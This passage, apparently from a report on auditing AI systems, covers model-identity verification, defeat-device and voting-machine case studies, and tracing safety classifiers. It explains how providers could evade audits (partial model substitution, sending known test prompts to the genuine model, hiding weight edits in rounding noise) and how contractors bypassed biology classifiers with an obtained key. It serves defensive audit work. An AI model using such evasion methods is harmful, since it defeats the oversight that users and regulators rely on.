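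They then tried to recreate eight quantized files from four repositories with unusually good documentation. Using only the model cards, they succeeded with one file. After they added the number format the publisher had used for each part of the model and a compiler setting that affects rounding, they reproduced seven of the eight exactly on Intel-type processors. Better records would have been enough to let others check the quantization of those seven files.

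Liu and Tsai's results suggest that accepting a near match is risky. In their experiments, someone could slightly alter about 0.2 percent of the weights, spread evenly through the model, and hide the changes among the ordinary differences between untampered builds. None of their statistical tests detected a more targeted edit.

### Why auditors need training records

Large training runs generally cannot be repeated bit for bit. The developer spreads the arithmetic over thousands of chips, and the order in which they add numbers can vary between runs, which changes the rounding. Each small difference affects every later step. Hardware also fails during long runs, and engineers restart the runs or change settings partway through. Even if exact repetition were possible, an auditor would need the training data and roughly as much computing power as the developer used.

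Liu and Tsai encountered the rounding problem on a far smaller task. Some quantized files depend on statistics that the publisher collects by running the finished model over a sample of text. Liu and Tsai recomputed these statistics for a small model, using the same text and software release. The structure matched, but none of the 186 sets of values was identical to the published one. When they used their own statistics to quantize the model, 141 of its 335 blocks of weights differed.

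For training, auditors have to rely on provenance records. A useful record would contain hashes of the datasets, training code, settings, intermediate checkpoints and final weights. An auditor could check that each stage starts from the previous stage's output and that the final hash matches the deployed weights.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) describes AIBoMGen, a tool that produces a signed inventory during training, with hashes and in-toto records. The Atlas system adds secure hardware, which can sign a statement of what software it ran, and logs designed to reveal later changes. Such records make it difficult for a developer to rewrite a model's history afterwards. They are less reliable if someone controlled the training system when the records were made, as the SolarWinds attackers controlled the build server.

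An AI bill of materials is supposed to be a machine-readable list of a model's components, such as its datasets, licence and base model. Erfan and colleagues used an automatic tool to generate one for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads, using whatever information the publishers had made available. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100. Basic fields such as the model's name were always present, but the tool could fill in only about a fifth of the model-card section, which covers datasets, limitations and evaluation results.

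About 39 percent of these inventories named a dataset. Dataset disclosure is rarer among models in general. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1.92 million models on Hugging Face, of which 7.1 percent declared their training datasets and 29.6 percent named the model they were based on.

Even a complete inventory of this kind would be weak audit evidence, because the tool copies what publishers write about their models. If a publisher leaves a dataset off the model card, the bill of materials will omit it too. An auditor who receives a bill of materials should therefore ask whether it came from the training system or from the documentation.

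## Cases in which code or devices contradicted the official record

Investigators in other fields have sometimes looked beyond a manufacturer's or agency's paperwork and examined the product itself. Four well-known cases involve diesel cars, voting machines, a DNA-analysis program and a model for detecting welfare fraud. The cases differ in how investigators got access and how directly the findings contradicted a written claim.

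### Volkswagen's diesel engines

A carmaker needs a certificate from the US Environmental Protection Agency before it can sell a model in the United States. According to the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT, 2016), the application must list every "auxiliary emission control device" on the vehicle, whether hardware or software, with the parameters each one senses and a justification for it. A device that weakens emission controls in normal driving is an illegal "defeat device" unless one of a few exceptions applies, such as preventing damage to the vehicle. Volkswagen did not disclose its defeat device in its applications, and its cars passed the official laboratory test, in which a car runs on rollers and follows a published speed profile.

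The ICCT gave West Virginia University a small project to find out how such cars performed on real roads. CAFEE (2019), the university's emissions research centre, put the award at about $69,387 and said serendipity played a major role in what followed.

For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them over five routes in California. They measured several pollutants, and nitrogen oxides (NOx) turned out to matter most. California's air regulator also tested two of the cars in its laboratory.

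| Car | NOx on the road, compared with the US limit | NOx in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit | Below the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit | Below the limit |
| BMW X5 | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on a hilly rural route | Not tested |

Thompson and colleagues had checked the cars for faults and found none, and they ran the road tests with warm engines, which normally emit less NOx than cold ones. But they could not tell from exhaust measurements why two of the cars emitted so much more on the road, and they confined their conclusions to the three vehicles. California regulators pursued the question. On September 18, 2015, the EPA accused Volkswagen of circumventing its tests, and the company publicly admitted using defeat devices.

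The cars' software explained the discrepancy. Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, analysed firmware (software built into a device) for the Bosch engine controller in the affected cars. They got it without going through Bosch, from Volkswagen's online portal for repair shops and from car-tuning enthusiasts, who also traded Bosch's internal descriptions of what each software function did. The test detection worked roughly like this:

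1. When the engine started, the software assumed that a test might be under way if the temperatures and air pressure were within wide limits. Most ordinary drives also met these conditions.
2. As the car moved, the software compared the distance travelled at each moment with upper and lower bounds based on known emissions tests.
3. Once the car had strayed outside every stored profile, the software ruled out a test and switched to its settings for normal driving.

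Later versions had up to ten profiles. For three of them, the software also checked whether the driver had turned the steering wheel more than 20 degrees, which is unnecessary when a car is being tested on rollers. Depending on the results of these checks, the software could change the fuel injection and the amount of exhaust gas recirculated to reduce NOx.

Bosch's documents called the logic that detected emissions tests an "acoustic condition", a name that suggests noise control. Contag and colleagues needed those documents to understand the code, but they had to read the code to learn what the condition actually did. They then wrote a program to search for the same logic in 926 firmware files spanning eight years, and found potential defeat devices in 406 of them. The program looked only for devices of Volkswagen's type, so a negative result did not show that a car had no defeat device.

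Researchers found a different type of defeat device by hand in firmware for the Fiat 500X. In February 2016, Fiat Chrysler had stated that its diesel cars had no mechanism for detecting a laboratory test or running emission controls only during one. The firmware, however, contained a timer. For the first 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, the car could clean its NOx-trapping catalyst on a schedule labelled "homologation", meaning official approval. After that, it could use only a "real driving" schedule, which cleaned the catalyst less often. Standard emissions tests last about as long as the timer.

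Contag and colleagues considered the timer a defeat device, which Fiat Chrysler had not acknowledged when they wrote. But the timer ran on every drive and did not detect tests, so part of the company's statement might be literally true.

Bosch apparently wrote the code for both carmakers, and each carmaker chose the settings for its own models. The Fiat software had switches that could have disabled the double schedule, so an auditor would have needed Fiat's settings as well as Bosch's code to know that the double schedule was active. An AI auditor may similarly need a customer's configuration as well as the developer's software.

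### California's review of voting machines

In 2007 California's secretary of state, Debra Bowen, commissioned a review of voting systems that the state had already certified. For each of three systems, made by Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia, one team read the documents, another read the source code, and a "red team" attacked working machines. Blaze's *California voting systems code review now released* gives the number of researchers as 42. According to Slashdot's *California to Start Review of Voting Machines*, vendors that did not submit their machines, documentation and source code by July 1 faced restrictions that could include decertification.

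Few other reviews have applied all three methods to the same products. But the teams in this review consulted one another and had different amounts of material and time, so it was not a controlled experiment.

The document teams were good at finding missing evidence. In *Documentation Assessment of the Diebold Voting System*, Hoke and Kettyle (2007) examined the laboratory reports behind the federal approval of Diebold's system. One laboratory had explained its hardware tests in reasonable detail, but the other had covered the software in 16 pages, with so little about its methods and results that a reader could not tell what it had tested. Hoke and Kettyle also found that the security policies Diebold filed with that laboratory were considerably stricter than those in its customer manuals, so a county could follow its manual and still run the system with weaker protection than the laboratory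 had been told to expect.

Hall and Quilter (2007), in *Documentation Review of the Hart InterCivic System 6.2.1 Voting System*, also found that the federal test reports contained too little information to support a certification decision. They had a higher opinion of Hart's manuals, which they used to run two mock elections in five hours with little trouble.

Hoke and Kettyle made one of their most serious findings by comparing the server that Diebold had supplied for the review with the configuration California had certified. They found numerous differences, and many security settings were disabled. The server also held a Diebold program for displaying election results, and they could find no evidence that anyone had submitted it for federal testing or state certification. They could not establish whether counties were using the same configuration.

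The other two teams could check Sequoia's written claims about its product's security. Blaze, Cordero and colleagues (2007), in *Source Code Review of the Sequoia Voting System*, reviewed parts of a system with more than 800,000 lines of code. Vigna, Kemmerer and colleagues, in *Security Evaluation of the Sequoia Voting System*, attacked the machines themselves. The teams contradicted several specific claims, including some about the Edge, Sequoia's touchscreen voting machine.

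| Sequoia's claim | What the reviewers found | Who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can produce or check the Edge's digital signatures without a secret value | The signing functions do not use the secret value | Blaze and colleagues |
| The system protects early votes with Triple DES encryption | It uses single DES, which is much weaker | Blaze and colleagues |
| The Edge keeps its firmware in read-only memory and uses checksums to detect tampering | The firmware is on a rewritable memory card, and no secure hardware check stops an altered version from running | Vigna and colleagues |
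| Users can change election data only through Sequoia's own application | Testers could connect to the database directly and take over its server | Vigna and colleagues |

Blaze and colleagues also found a logging function in the device that prepares voters' access cards. Other parts of the program called it whenever there was an event to record, but it only reported success and recorded nothing. Someone reading only those parts would have concluded that the device kept a log.

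The code reviewers estimated that reading every line would have taken the team over a year, and they warned that their approach was particularly unlikely to find a deliberately hidden backdoor. They also lacked the full build environment, so they could not confirm that Sequoia's machines ran the code they had read.

Vigna and colleagues had access to the voting machines themselves. They built a working attack that used a doctored memory cartridge to replace the Edge's firmware, with no visible sign to the user. They also wrote malicious firmware that could recognise the machine's pre-election accuracy test, which would let it count correctly during the test and miscount during the election.

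Bishop (2007) explains in *Overview of Red Team Reports* that the red teams showed someone could compromise all three systems if no outside precautions prevented it. They did not assess how well a county's locks, seals and staff procedures would have stopped the same attacks. A successful attack in a test room is also no evidence that anyone had altered an election. The vendors strongly criticised the results.

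On August 3, 2007, Bowen withdrew approval from the three systems and reapproved them under conditions, according to the California Secretary of State's office. The document reviews alone would have given Bowen grounds to doubt the earlier certification, since the laboratory reports did not support it. But no one could have learned from Sequoia's manuals that the signing functions ignored their key.

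### New York's DNA software

New York City's medical examiner's office developed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) to interpret DNA samples that contain material from several people. The program compares the probability of the evidence if a suspect contributed to the mixture with its probability if an unknown person did instead. The office's scientists published a description of the method, and the office used the program in more than 1,300 criminal cases.

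Defence lawyers tried for years to have their own experts examine the source code. In 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered the office to provide it in the case of Kevin Johnson, on condition that the defence kept it confidential. The defence's expert, Nathaniel Adams, found a step in the code that was missing from the published description. The program left a DNA location out of the calculation if the variants found there were, taken together, very common in the population.

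Adams established from the code that the step existed. Jeanna Matthews and colleagues tested its effect on results in *The Right to Confront Your Accusers* (2019), using samples from the office's own validation study. The step affected 104 of 439 samples, or about 24 percent, and skewed the results towards including people whose DNA was not in the mixture.

Caproni lifted the confidentiality order in 2017 at the request of the news organisation ProPublica, which published the code. Other defendants' experts could then examine it too, but the office had already replaced FST with another program for new cases.

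### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Rotterdam used a machine-learning model from 2017 to 2021 to help decide which welfare recipients to investigate. The model combined 315 pieces of information about each person into a risk score. The city justified the system as a way to direct investigators towards people more likely to have broken the rules.

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, worked with WIRED on *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). They got the code through freedom-of-information requests, and the city added the model file when it faced possible court action. The journalists also obtained the training data, which covered 12,707 earlier investigations. With the model file, they could score invented people and change one characteristic at a time, which no list of inputs would have allowed.

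Inspection of the system showed that being a woman, having children or struggling with Dutch could raise a person's score. For some of the caseworkers' written comments, the system recorded only whether a comment existed, so praise and criticism had the same effect.

The Rotterdam case is a less clear example of code contradicting the official record than the others. The city's own court of audit had warned in 2021 that the system could produce biased results, and the city had stopped using it before the journalists published. The city's general justification was also too vague for one finding to refute. The journalists mainly added details missing from the official documents about how the model treated particular people.

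### Access, specific claims and selection bias

None of these investigators depended entirely on the goodwill of the organisation they were examining. Cars and their firmware were available to outsiders, California could withhold certification, a judge could order disclosure, and Dutch law gave journalists a right to request records. Access was harder where such means were missing or disputed. eWeek's *Court Muddies Sequoia E-voting Evaluation* reported Sequoia's argument that a county would breach its licence by giving its machines to outside analysts. An AI model that runs only on its developer's servers is even harder to obtain, unless the developer agrees or the law requires it.

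The clearest contradictions involved specific claims that could be tested, such as whether a car meets a NOx limit on a given route or whether a program uses its secret key. A claim that a system is "secure" is harder to test. Vigna and colleagues recount that a consultancy, Pacific Design Engineering, evaluated the Sequoia system for Alameda County in 2006 and called it "inherently secure". The consultants had noticed that someone with physical access to an Edge could discover its fixed encryption keys, but they thought the county's planned precautions were adequate. The 2007 red team found similar weaknesses but reached the opposite verdict, largely because its instructions required it to ignore such precautions.

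The four cases are also a biased sample, because they are well known for what the investigators found. Inspections that confirm the paperwork rarely make the news, and many are probably never published. Some are public, though. Programs rebuilt from TrueCrypt's source code closely matched the official ones. The BMW in the West Virginia study met the limit on most routes, and it is much less famous than the two Volkswagens. Hart's manuals also held up when Hall and Quilter tried to run an election with them.

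Inspections of a whole group better show how often the record is wrong. California examined voting systems because they were in use, and all three fell short, although the red teams' assumptions made that more likely. After the Volkswagen scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models. According to the University of Michigan, about 90 percent met the emissions limit in the laboratory but exceeded it on the road. A later ICCT analysis of 1,400 government tests found "suspicious" NOx levels in 77 to 100 percent of results, depending on the category, using thresholds the ICCT had developed itself.

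Even these figures do not measure false paperwork directly. Many of the carmakers claimed that the exceptions covered their devices rather than hiding them, so regulators had to settle a legal question as well as a factual one. Diesel manufacturers also had an unusually strong incentive to use such devices, because cutting NOx reduced performance or fuel economy. Their failure rate is therefore a poor guide to how often AI developers' system cards are wrong.

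## Checking that the model being served is the model that was tested

An evaluation of an AI model can mislead if customers receive a different model or an altered copy of the one that was tested. Volkswagen's laboratory emissions results were misleading in a similar way, because they were genuine but came from engine settings that its cars rarely used on the road. An auditor can compare samples of output from the tested model and the served one, or ask the provider (whoever runs the model for customers) for technical proof of which model it is running.

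### How the two come to differ

Cost is one common reason a provider might serve a different model from the one that was tested. A provider can quantize a model to fewer bits per weight, which makes it cheaper to run and usually changes its answers only slightly. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that even slight changes might affect safety. A provider can also route requests to a smaller model, either always or only when the advertised one is overloaded. Or it may update a model without changing its name, so customers start getting different answers even though they have changed nothing.

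Developers sometimes enter a special version of a model in a public test. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights anyone can download, but entered a different version in LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers from unnamed models. Meta's launch announcement gave the entry's score of 1417 and called it an "experimental chat version". LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (both quoted in Willison, 2025).

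LMArena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder (2025) reports that the experimental version consistently wrote longer answers, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. LMArena then added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd, according to a social-media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customized entries, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges, and Meta had labelled its entry "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". But the label did not make clear that the score was a poor guide to the model readers could download. LMArena changed its policies afterwards. An auditor could have noticed this mismatch by comparing version names. That is a sensible first check, but it only works if the provider labels its models accurately.

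### Two-sample tests

A language model chooses each token partly at random, so it usually gives different answers to the same question. An auditor therefore has to collect answers from both the tested model and the public service, using the same prompts and settings, and test whether the two sets could plausibly have come from one model. Statisticians call this a two-sample test.

If the developer has published the weights, the auditor can use them to generate answers independently and compare these with the service's answers. For a closed model, an evaluator can save answers during the original tests and compare them with the service's answers later.

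Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measured the distance between the two samples with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = E[k(x,x′)] − 2E[k(x,y)] + E[k(y,y′)]

Here x and x′ are separate answers from the tested model, y and y′ are separate answers from the served model, k measures how similar two answers are, and E is the average over many pairs. Gao and colleagues mainly used the number of positions at which two answers have the same token as k.

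Suppose answers are 50 tokens long, and two answers from the same source match at 12 positions on average, for both sources. If answers from different sources match at only 9 positions on average, MMD² is 12 − (2 × 9) + 12 = 6. If both samples came from the same model, all three averages would be about 12 and MMD² would be close to zero.

To find out how large a value could arise by chance, the auditor can pool the answers, split them at random into two new groups and recalculate the statistic, repeating this many times. If very few random splits give a value as large as the original, the two sources probably differ.

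In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, Gao and colleagues' test detected quantization and watermarking (hidden statistical patterns that identify a text as AI-generated) with a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4 percent. The test was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It could also detect that someone had trained a model further on 1,000 examples, even if those examples were code and the test prompts were Wikipedia passages.

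Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (points of access to a particular model) that nine companies offered for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. They flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights. They flagged 11 of the 31, and each audit cost less than a dollar. At the time, only two of the companies disclosed optimizations that could change a model's answers.

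Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. Its Llama-3 8B endpoint was given a passage about a book of film interviews to continue, and all three sample answers named the same publisher and year, while the reference answers varied. By the MMD measure, this endpoint was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, was. But the test can't identify the cause of a difference, which might be quantization, a faulty setting or a deliberate swap.

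One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says no provider saw the results before publication. The figures are also more than two years old, so they are better evidence that undisclosed differences occur than evidence of how any provider behaves now.

### How many answers an auditor needs

The number of answers needed depends mainly on how small a difference the auditor wants to detect. Suppose the tested model answers a certain kind of borderline request 60 percent of the time and refuses the rest, and the auditor wants to be able to notice if the served model answers only 50 percent. By convention, the auditor might accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. The number of answers required from each model is approximately:

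n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the two chosen error rates. The middle term measures how much the results vary by chance, and the last term is the square of the difference between the two rates being compared.

The number of answers an auditor needs grows with the inverse square of the difference to be detected, so a provider that substitutes only some of the answers is much harder to catch. If it sends a fifth of requests to the other model, the overall answer rate falls only to 58 percent, and the auditor needs about 9,500 answers from each source instead of 385. A test that uses the whole text, as MMD does, gets more information from each answer, but partial substitution weakens it too.

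### Partial substitution and false alarms

Cai and colleagues tested several methods against a provider trying to avoid detection. When a fifth of the answers came from a quantized copy of a large Llama model, the MMD test flagged the mixture no more often than it would have flagged the original model. On smaller models, it rarely detected quantization even when every answer came from the quantized copy. These results are considerably worse than those of Gao and colleagues, so an auditor should measure the test's power on the model in question before treating a pass as reassuring.

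Fingerprinting methods are meant to identify a model by its characteristic style. According to Cai and colleagues, earlier researchers trained a classifier that distinguished unrelated models with about 98 percent accuracy, and larger from smaller models in the same series with about 80 percent. When Cai and colleagues used the same approach to separate models from their own quantized copies, accuracy was about 50 percent, no better than guessing. Asking a model its name is even less reliable. It may give its family name correctly but seldom its size or precision, and a provider can instruct it to give a different name.

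Standard benchmarks are also poor at detecting quantization. The original Llama-3 70B scored 78.2 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and a quantized copy scored 77.8. A dishonest provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model, much as the Volkswagen software recognised the official driving profiles. Auditors can make this harder by using new prompts that resemble ordinary traffic.

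An audit can also wrongly flag an honest provider. Providers choose their own system prompts, software and temperature (a setting for how random the answers are), often without documenting them. *API-TAIL* (2026) warns that an auditor who compares a service with only one reference setup may mistake these choices for the substitution of a different model. In its method, the auditor runs the advertised model locally and calculates how likely that model would be to produce each text the service returned, adjusting for temperature.

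*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measures how often one audit method confuses changed settings with a changed model. The audit estimates what share of a service's answers come from something other than the reference model. In each of these experiments, the change affected every answer:

| What changed | Estimated share of substituted answers | How often the audit raised a flag |
|---|---|---|
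| Temperature, slightly | 4% | 8% |
| Temperature, to a much higher value | 11% | 30% |
| Temperature, to zero | 30% | 60% |
| Reasoning effort, between lowest and highest | 14% | 61% |
| The underlying model | 53% | 78% |

The paper emphasises the contrast between the first and last rows. The fourth row is less encouraging because the audit flagged an honest change in reasoning effort 61 percent of the time. The estimated share is a better guide than the flag, but it was only 53 percent when the true share was 100 percent. An auditor who gets a positive result therefore needs to ask the provider about its settings before accusing it of swapping models.

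Using two different methods can help auditors check a served model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to provide access to well-known models. The fingerprinting tool LLMmap and the test by Gao and colleagues both indicated that one service's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed from the official versions. The paper cautions that passing Gao and colleagues' test does not certify that a service is faithful, since the test covers only the sampled prompts.

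### Log probabilities and rounding

Some providers return log probabilities, which show how much probability the model assigned to each token. These carry much more information than the text alone, and Cai and colleagues regard them as the strongest evidence available from software, though still not accurate enough. An auditor who has the weights can run the model and compare its log probabilities with those the service returns. An auditor without the weights can record the service's log probabilities for a fixed set of prompts during the evaluation, then check later whether they have changed.

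Providers decide whether auditors can check a served model's identity, because they control what information about its output auditors can see. In March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek offered log probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens at each position, while Anthropic and Mistral offered none. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that outside auditors often see only what ordinary users see, and tries to identify models from the reasoning summaries that some services display.

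Cai and colleagues tried checking for identical answers with the temperature set to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token. Across 100 prompts and two open models, the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those the researchers generated themselves.

The main difficulty is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only four significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1,000 and rounds, it gets 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,001 after rounding. Graphics processors round in the same way, but keep far more digits. The order of the additions can depend on the chip, the software and how many other customers' requests the processor is handling at once.

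Rounding differences usually have a negligible effect. But when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may then differ. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token, rounding can also change which parts it uses.

*TOPLOC* compares such calculations using a hash that stays similar when the inputs are similar. Ordinary cryptographic hashes don't work here because the slightest change in the input changes them completely. The provider hashes some of the model's internal activity while it answers, and someone with the weights can repeat the calculation and check that the hashes are close enough. In the published tests, this detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, without false alarms, across several types of hardware. Like the stronger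 proofs, it requires the provider's cooperation.

### Remote attestation

Remote attestation is a signed statement from hardware about which software it is running. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. It works roughly as follows:

1. As the protected environment starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads. The software can hash the model's weights in turn.
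2. The hardware signs the hashes with a key that the manufacturer vouches for.
3. The customer or auditor checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the approved software and weights.
4. If they match, the customer sends requests over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected environment.

Cai and colleagues measured how much the protection slowed a small Llama model running on one NVIDIA H100 processor. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protected version produced 943 tokens a second, less than 3 percent below the ordinary version's 971. The wait for the first token grew by 16 percent, from 68 to 79 milliseconds. Speed fell by about 15 percent when the model handled one request at a time, but a busy provider would seldom operate that way.

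The third step requires the most preparation because an auditor can't interpret a hash until someone has reviewed the approved software and established which hash belongs to it. Reproducible builds help establish the hash of the code, and a signed model package can supply the expected hashes of the weights.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle requests too demanding for its devices, combines attestation with a public log. Apple records the hash of each production software release in the log, which is designed to reveal later changes, and makes the releases available to outside researchers. A customer's device sends data only to a server that attests to running a release in the log. As long as the attestation is sound, Apple therefore cannot give some customers a version it has hidden from researchers.

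Attestation replaces trust in the provider with trust in the hardware maker. NVIDIA's threat model for the H100 excludes sophisticated physical attacks, according to *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an overview by the consultancy noze. This gap matters in an audit because the company being audited usually has physical control of the machines.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information that makes it true. A provider could use one to prove that a particular set of weights produced a particular answer while keeping the weights secret. The customer would not have to trust the provider's hardware or staff, but such proofs have long been too slow for large models. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) reports that the best existing method is thousands of times slower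 than running the model.

Researchers have since made considerable progress. *NANOZK* proves the calculation in each of the model's layers separately, while *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh et al., 2026) covers the generation of a whole answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype that the company built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare.

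With FlashProve, the provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of one exact set of weights. It can then produce a proof that those weights generated a given answer, which anyone can check without the weights or a graphics processor. Anthropic tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, this time the downloadable version. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the main costs:

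| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Commit to the weights | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Produce proofs | About 110 tokens a second on one H100, or 72 to 94 times the processor time of running the model normally |
| Download a proof | About 19 megabytes for a 1,024-token request |
| Check a proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |

Before FlashProve, the only proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. FlashProve still takes too much computation to use on every answer, but an auditor could ask for proofs of a random sample. Proving one answer in 1,000 would add only 7 to 9 percent to the provider's processor time.

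Sampling would also work well against partial substitution. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that a batch of 24 requests took less than four minutes to prove. If a provider had used a different model for a fifth of its answers and the auditor chose 24 at random, the chance of picking only genuine ones would be 0.8²⁴, or about 1 in 200. The provider would have to record all its answers before learning which ones the auditor had chosen. It would also have to control rounding carefully when serving the model, because each proof applies to one exactly specified calculation.

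The commitment identifies a set of weights but does not show that an evaluator tested them. To establish that, the evaluator also needs proofs for the test answers and has to check that they refer to the same commitment as proofs from the public service.

FlashProve is limited to 1,024 tokens per request, too few for long conversations or most work by AI agents, and the published measurements use a version of Maverick with 4-bit weights. The team proved the protocol's main security properties in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. But Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system, so someone still has to compare them. According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*, neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy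 FlashProve.

For now, auditors of a commercial service mostly have to rely on statistical tests. These are cheap enough to repeat, so an evaluator could run the same comparison every day and investigate when the answers shift. This fits the recommendation by Brundage and colleagues that auditors monitor fast-changing parts of a system automatically and withdraw a conclusion once its assumptions no longer hold.

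### The same model with different safeguards

Even a perfect proof of a model's identity does not show whether its safeguards are the ones the developer described. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 share weights, so a proof tied to those weights would be equally valid for an answer from either. An auditor could also have confirmed that the contractors on Anthropic's feedback platforms were using the right model even while the biological-weapons classifiers were off.

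Statistical tests may detect a missing safeguard if the safeguard would have changed some of the sampled answers. But a biological-weapons classifier should not affect ordinary conversations, so an auditor who tests with passages from Wikipedia will probably get the same answers whether the classifier is on or off. The auditor would have to include prompts that should trigger it.

Attestation can cover more than the model if the provider also runs the classifier and the code that calls it inside the protected environment. The auditor can then confirm that the approved classifier is on that server, but still has to check whether every request reaches it, which may depend on settings on other machines.

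## Tracing a safeguard through configuration and code

Some requests can bypass a safety classifier even when the model and the classifier both match the developer's description. To test a claim such as "a safety classifier screens all traffic to this model", an auditor has to follow requests through the settings and code that connect the classifier to the model. The auditor lists every entry point to the model, reads the routing rules and exemptions, checks the classifier's version and threshold, sends harmless marked requests, and compares the results with the logs.

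### What the claim covers

An auditor can find out which models a safeguard claim covers before opening a settings file. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that its classifiers "monitor model inputs and outputs in real time" and block dangerous information. The claim covered models with "ASL-3" protections, the stricter of the two levels of safeguards Anthropic was then using. These models included Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 but not Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic thought had less potential for dangerous misuse.

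Anthropic also listed exemptions from the classifiers. A large life sciences company could have up to 10,000. There was no limit on exemptions for users of the government version of Claude, who need US Secret or Top Secret clearance. A few hundred other people were also exempt. Anthropic said it vetted these cases manually.

The claim to trace is therefore that every request to an ASL-3 model goes through the classifiers unless it comes from someone Anthropic has vetted and exempted. The document did not list the contractors on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms as exempt, so by its account the classifiers should have screened their conversations.

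### Listing the entry points

Developers publicly disclose some entry points. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) states that Anthropic serves Claude through its own API (the interface that other companies' software uses), Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. In its February risk report, the company also described a separate route for outside hackers whom it pays to look for ways past the classifiers, and model variants, used mainly for safety testing, that refuse fewer requests.

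Starting at the servers that hold the weights and working backwards is more reliable than compiling a list from documents, which will omit whatever their writers forgot. The auditor identifies which programs have permission to send requests to those servers, then who can use each program, and continues until every route ends at a customer, an employee or an automated job. Network rules and lists of active access keys are good evidence. So are the records a company uses to divide computing costs among its teams, because even a forgotten platform uses processors that somebody has to pay for.

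The search is easier if engineers define their infrastructure in files instead of setting up machines by hand. In October 2024, Anthropic published non-binding plans for its ASL-3 protections that would require this for all new production infrastructure, with its security team reviewing changes. An auditor could search such files for every service that calls a given model, but would still need to search older systems separately.

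The auditor also has to consider how people could misuse the access keys on the list. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key and had used models outside their assigned work. The Next Web reports that one of these models was Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks with no blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic closed the route the day it learned of it. A diagram of the intended routes would have omitted this one, but a list of active keys and the models each could reach might have exposed it.

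### Why a random sample can miss a path

An auditor might hope to skip the list and simply check a random sample of requests. Suppose one unscreened path carries a share *p* of all traffic. The chance that a random sample of *n* requests contains nothing from that path is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the path carries 0.1 percent of traffic, a sample of 1,000 requests misses it with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. A sample of 3,000 misses it about 5 percent of the time. For a 95 percent chance of including at least one request from a path, an auditor needs a sample size of about 3 divided by the path's share of traffic.

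A path can carry this small a share of traffic and still matter. Anthropic's contractors had about 133 million exchanges with its models over eleven months, or roughly 400,000 a day. On a hypothetical service handling 400 million exchanges a day, that would be 0.1 percent. An auditor with a complete list of paths would find the contractor platforms regardless of their share of traffic.

The formula also assumes that the auditor samples from all traffic and can tell whether the classifier screened each request, but either assumption may be false. A sample from the classifier's own log would contain only requests that reached the classifier. Test requests sent through the public app can't replace a sample of all traffic, because they don't pass through a contractor's platform, however many the auditor sends.

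Sampling is still a useful check on the list. If a sampled request arrived by a route that isn't on the list, the list is incomplete.

### Routing rules and exemptions

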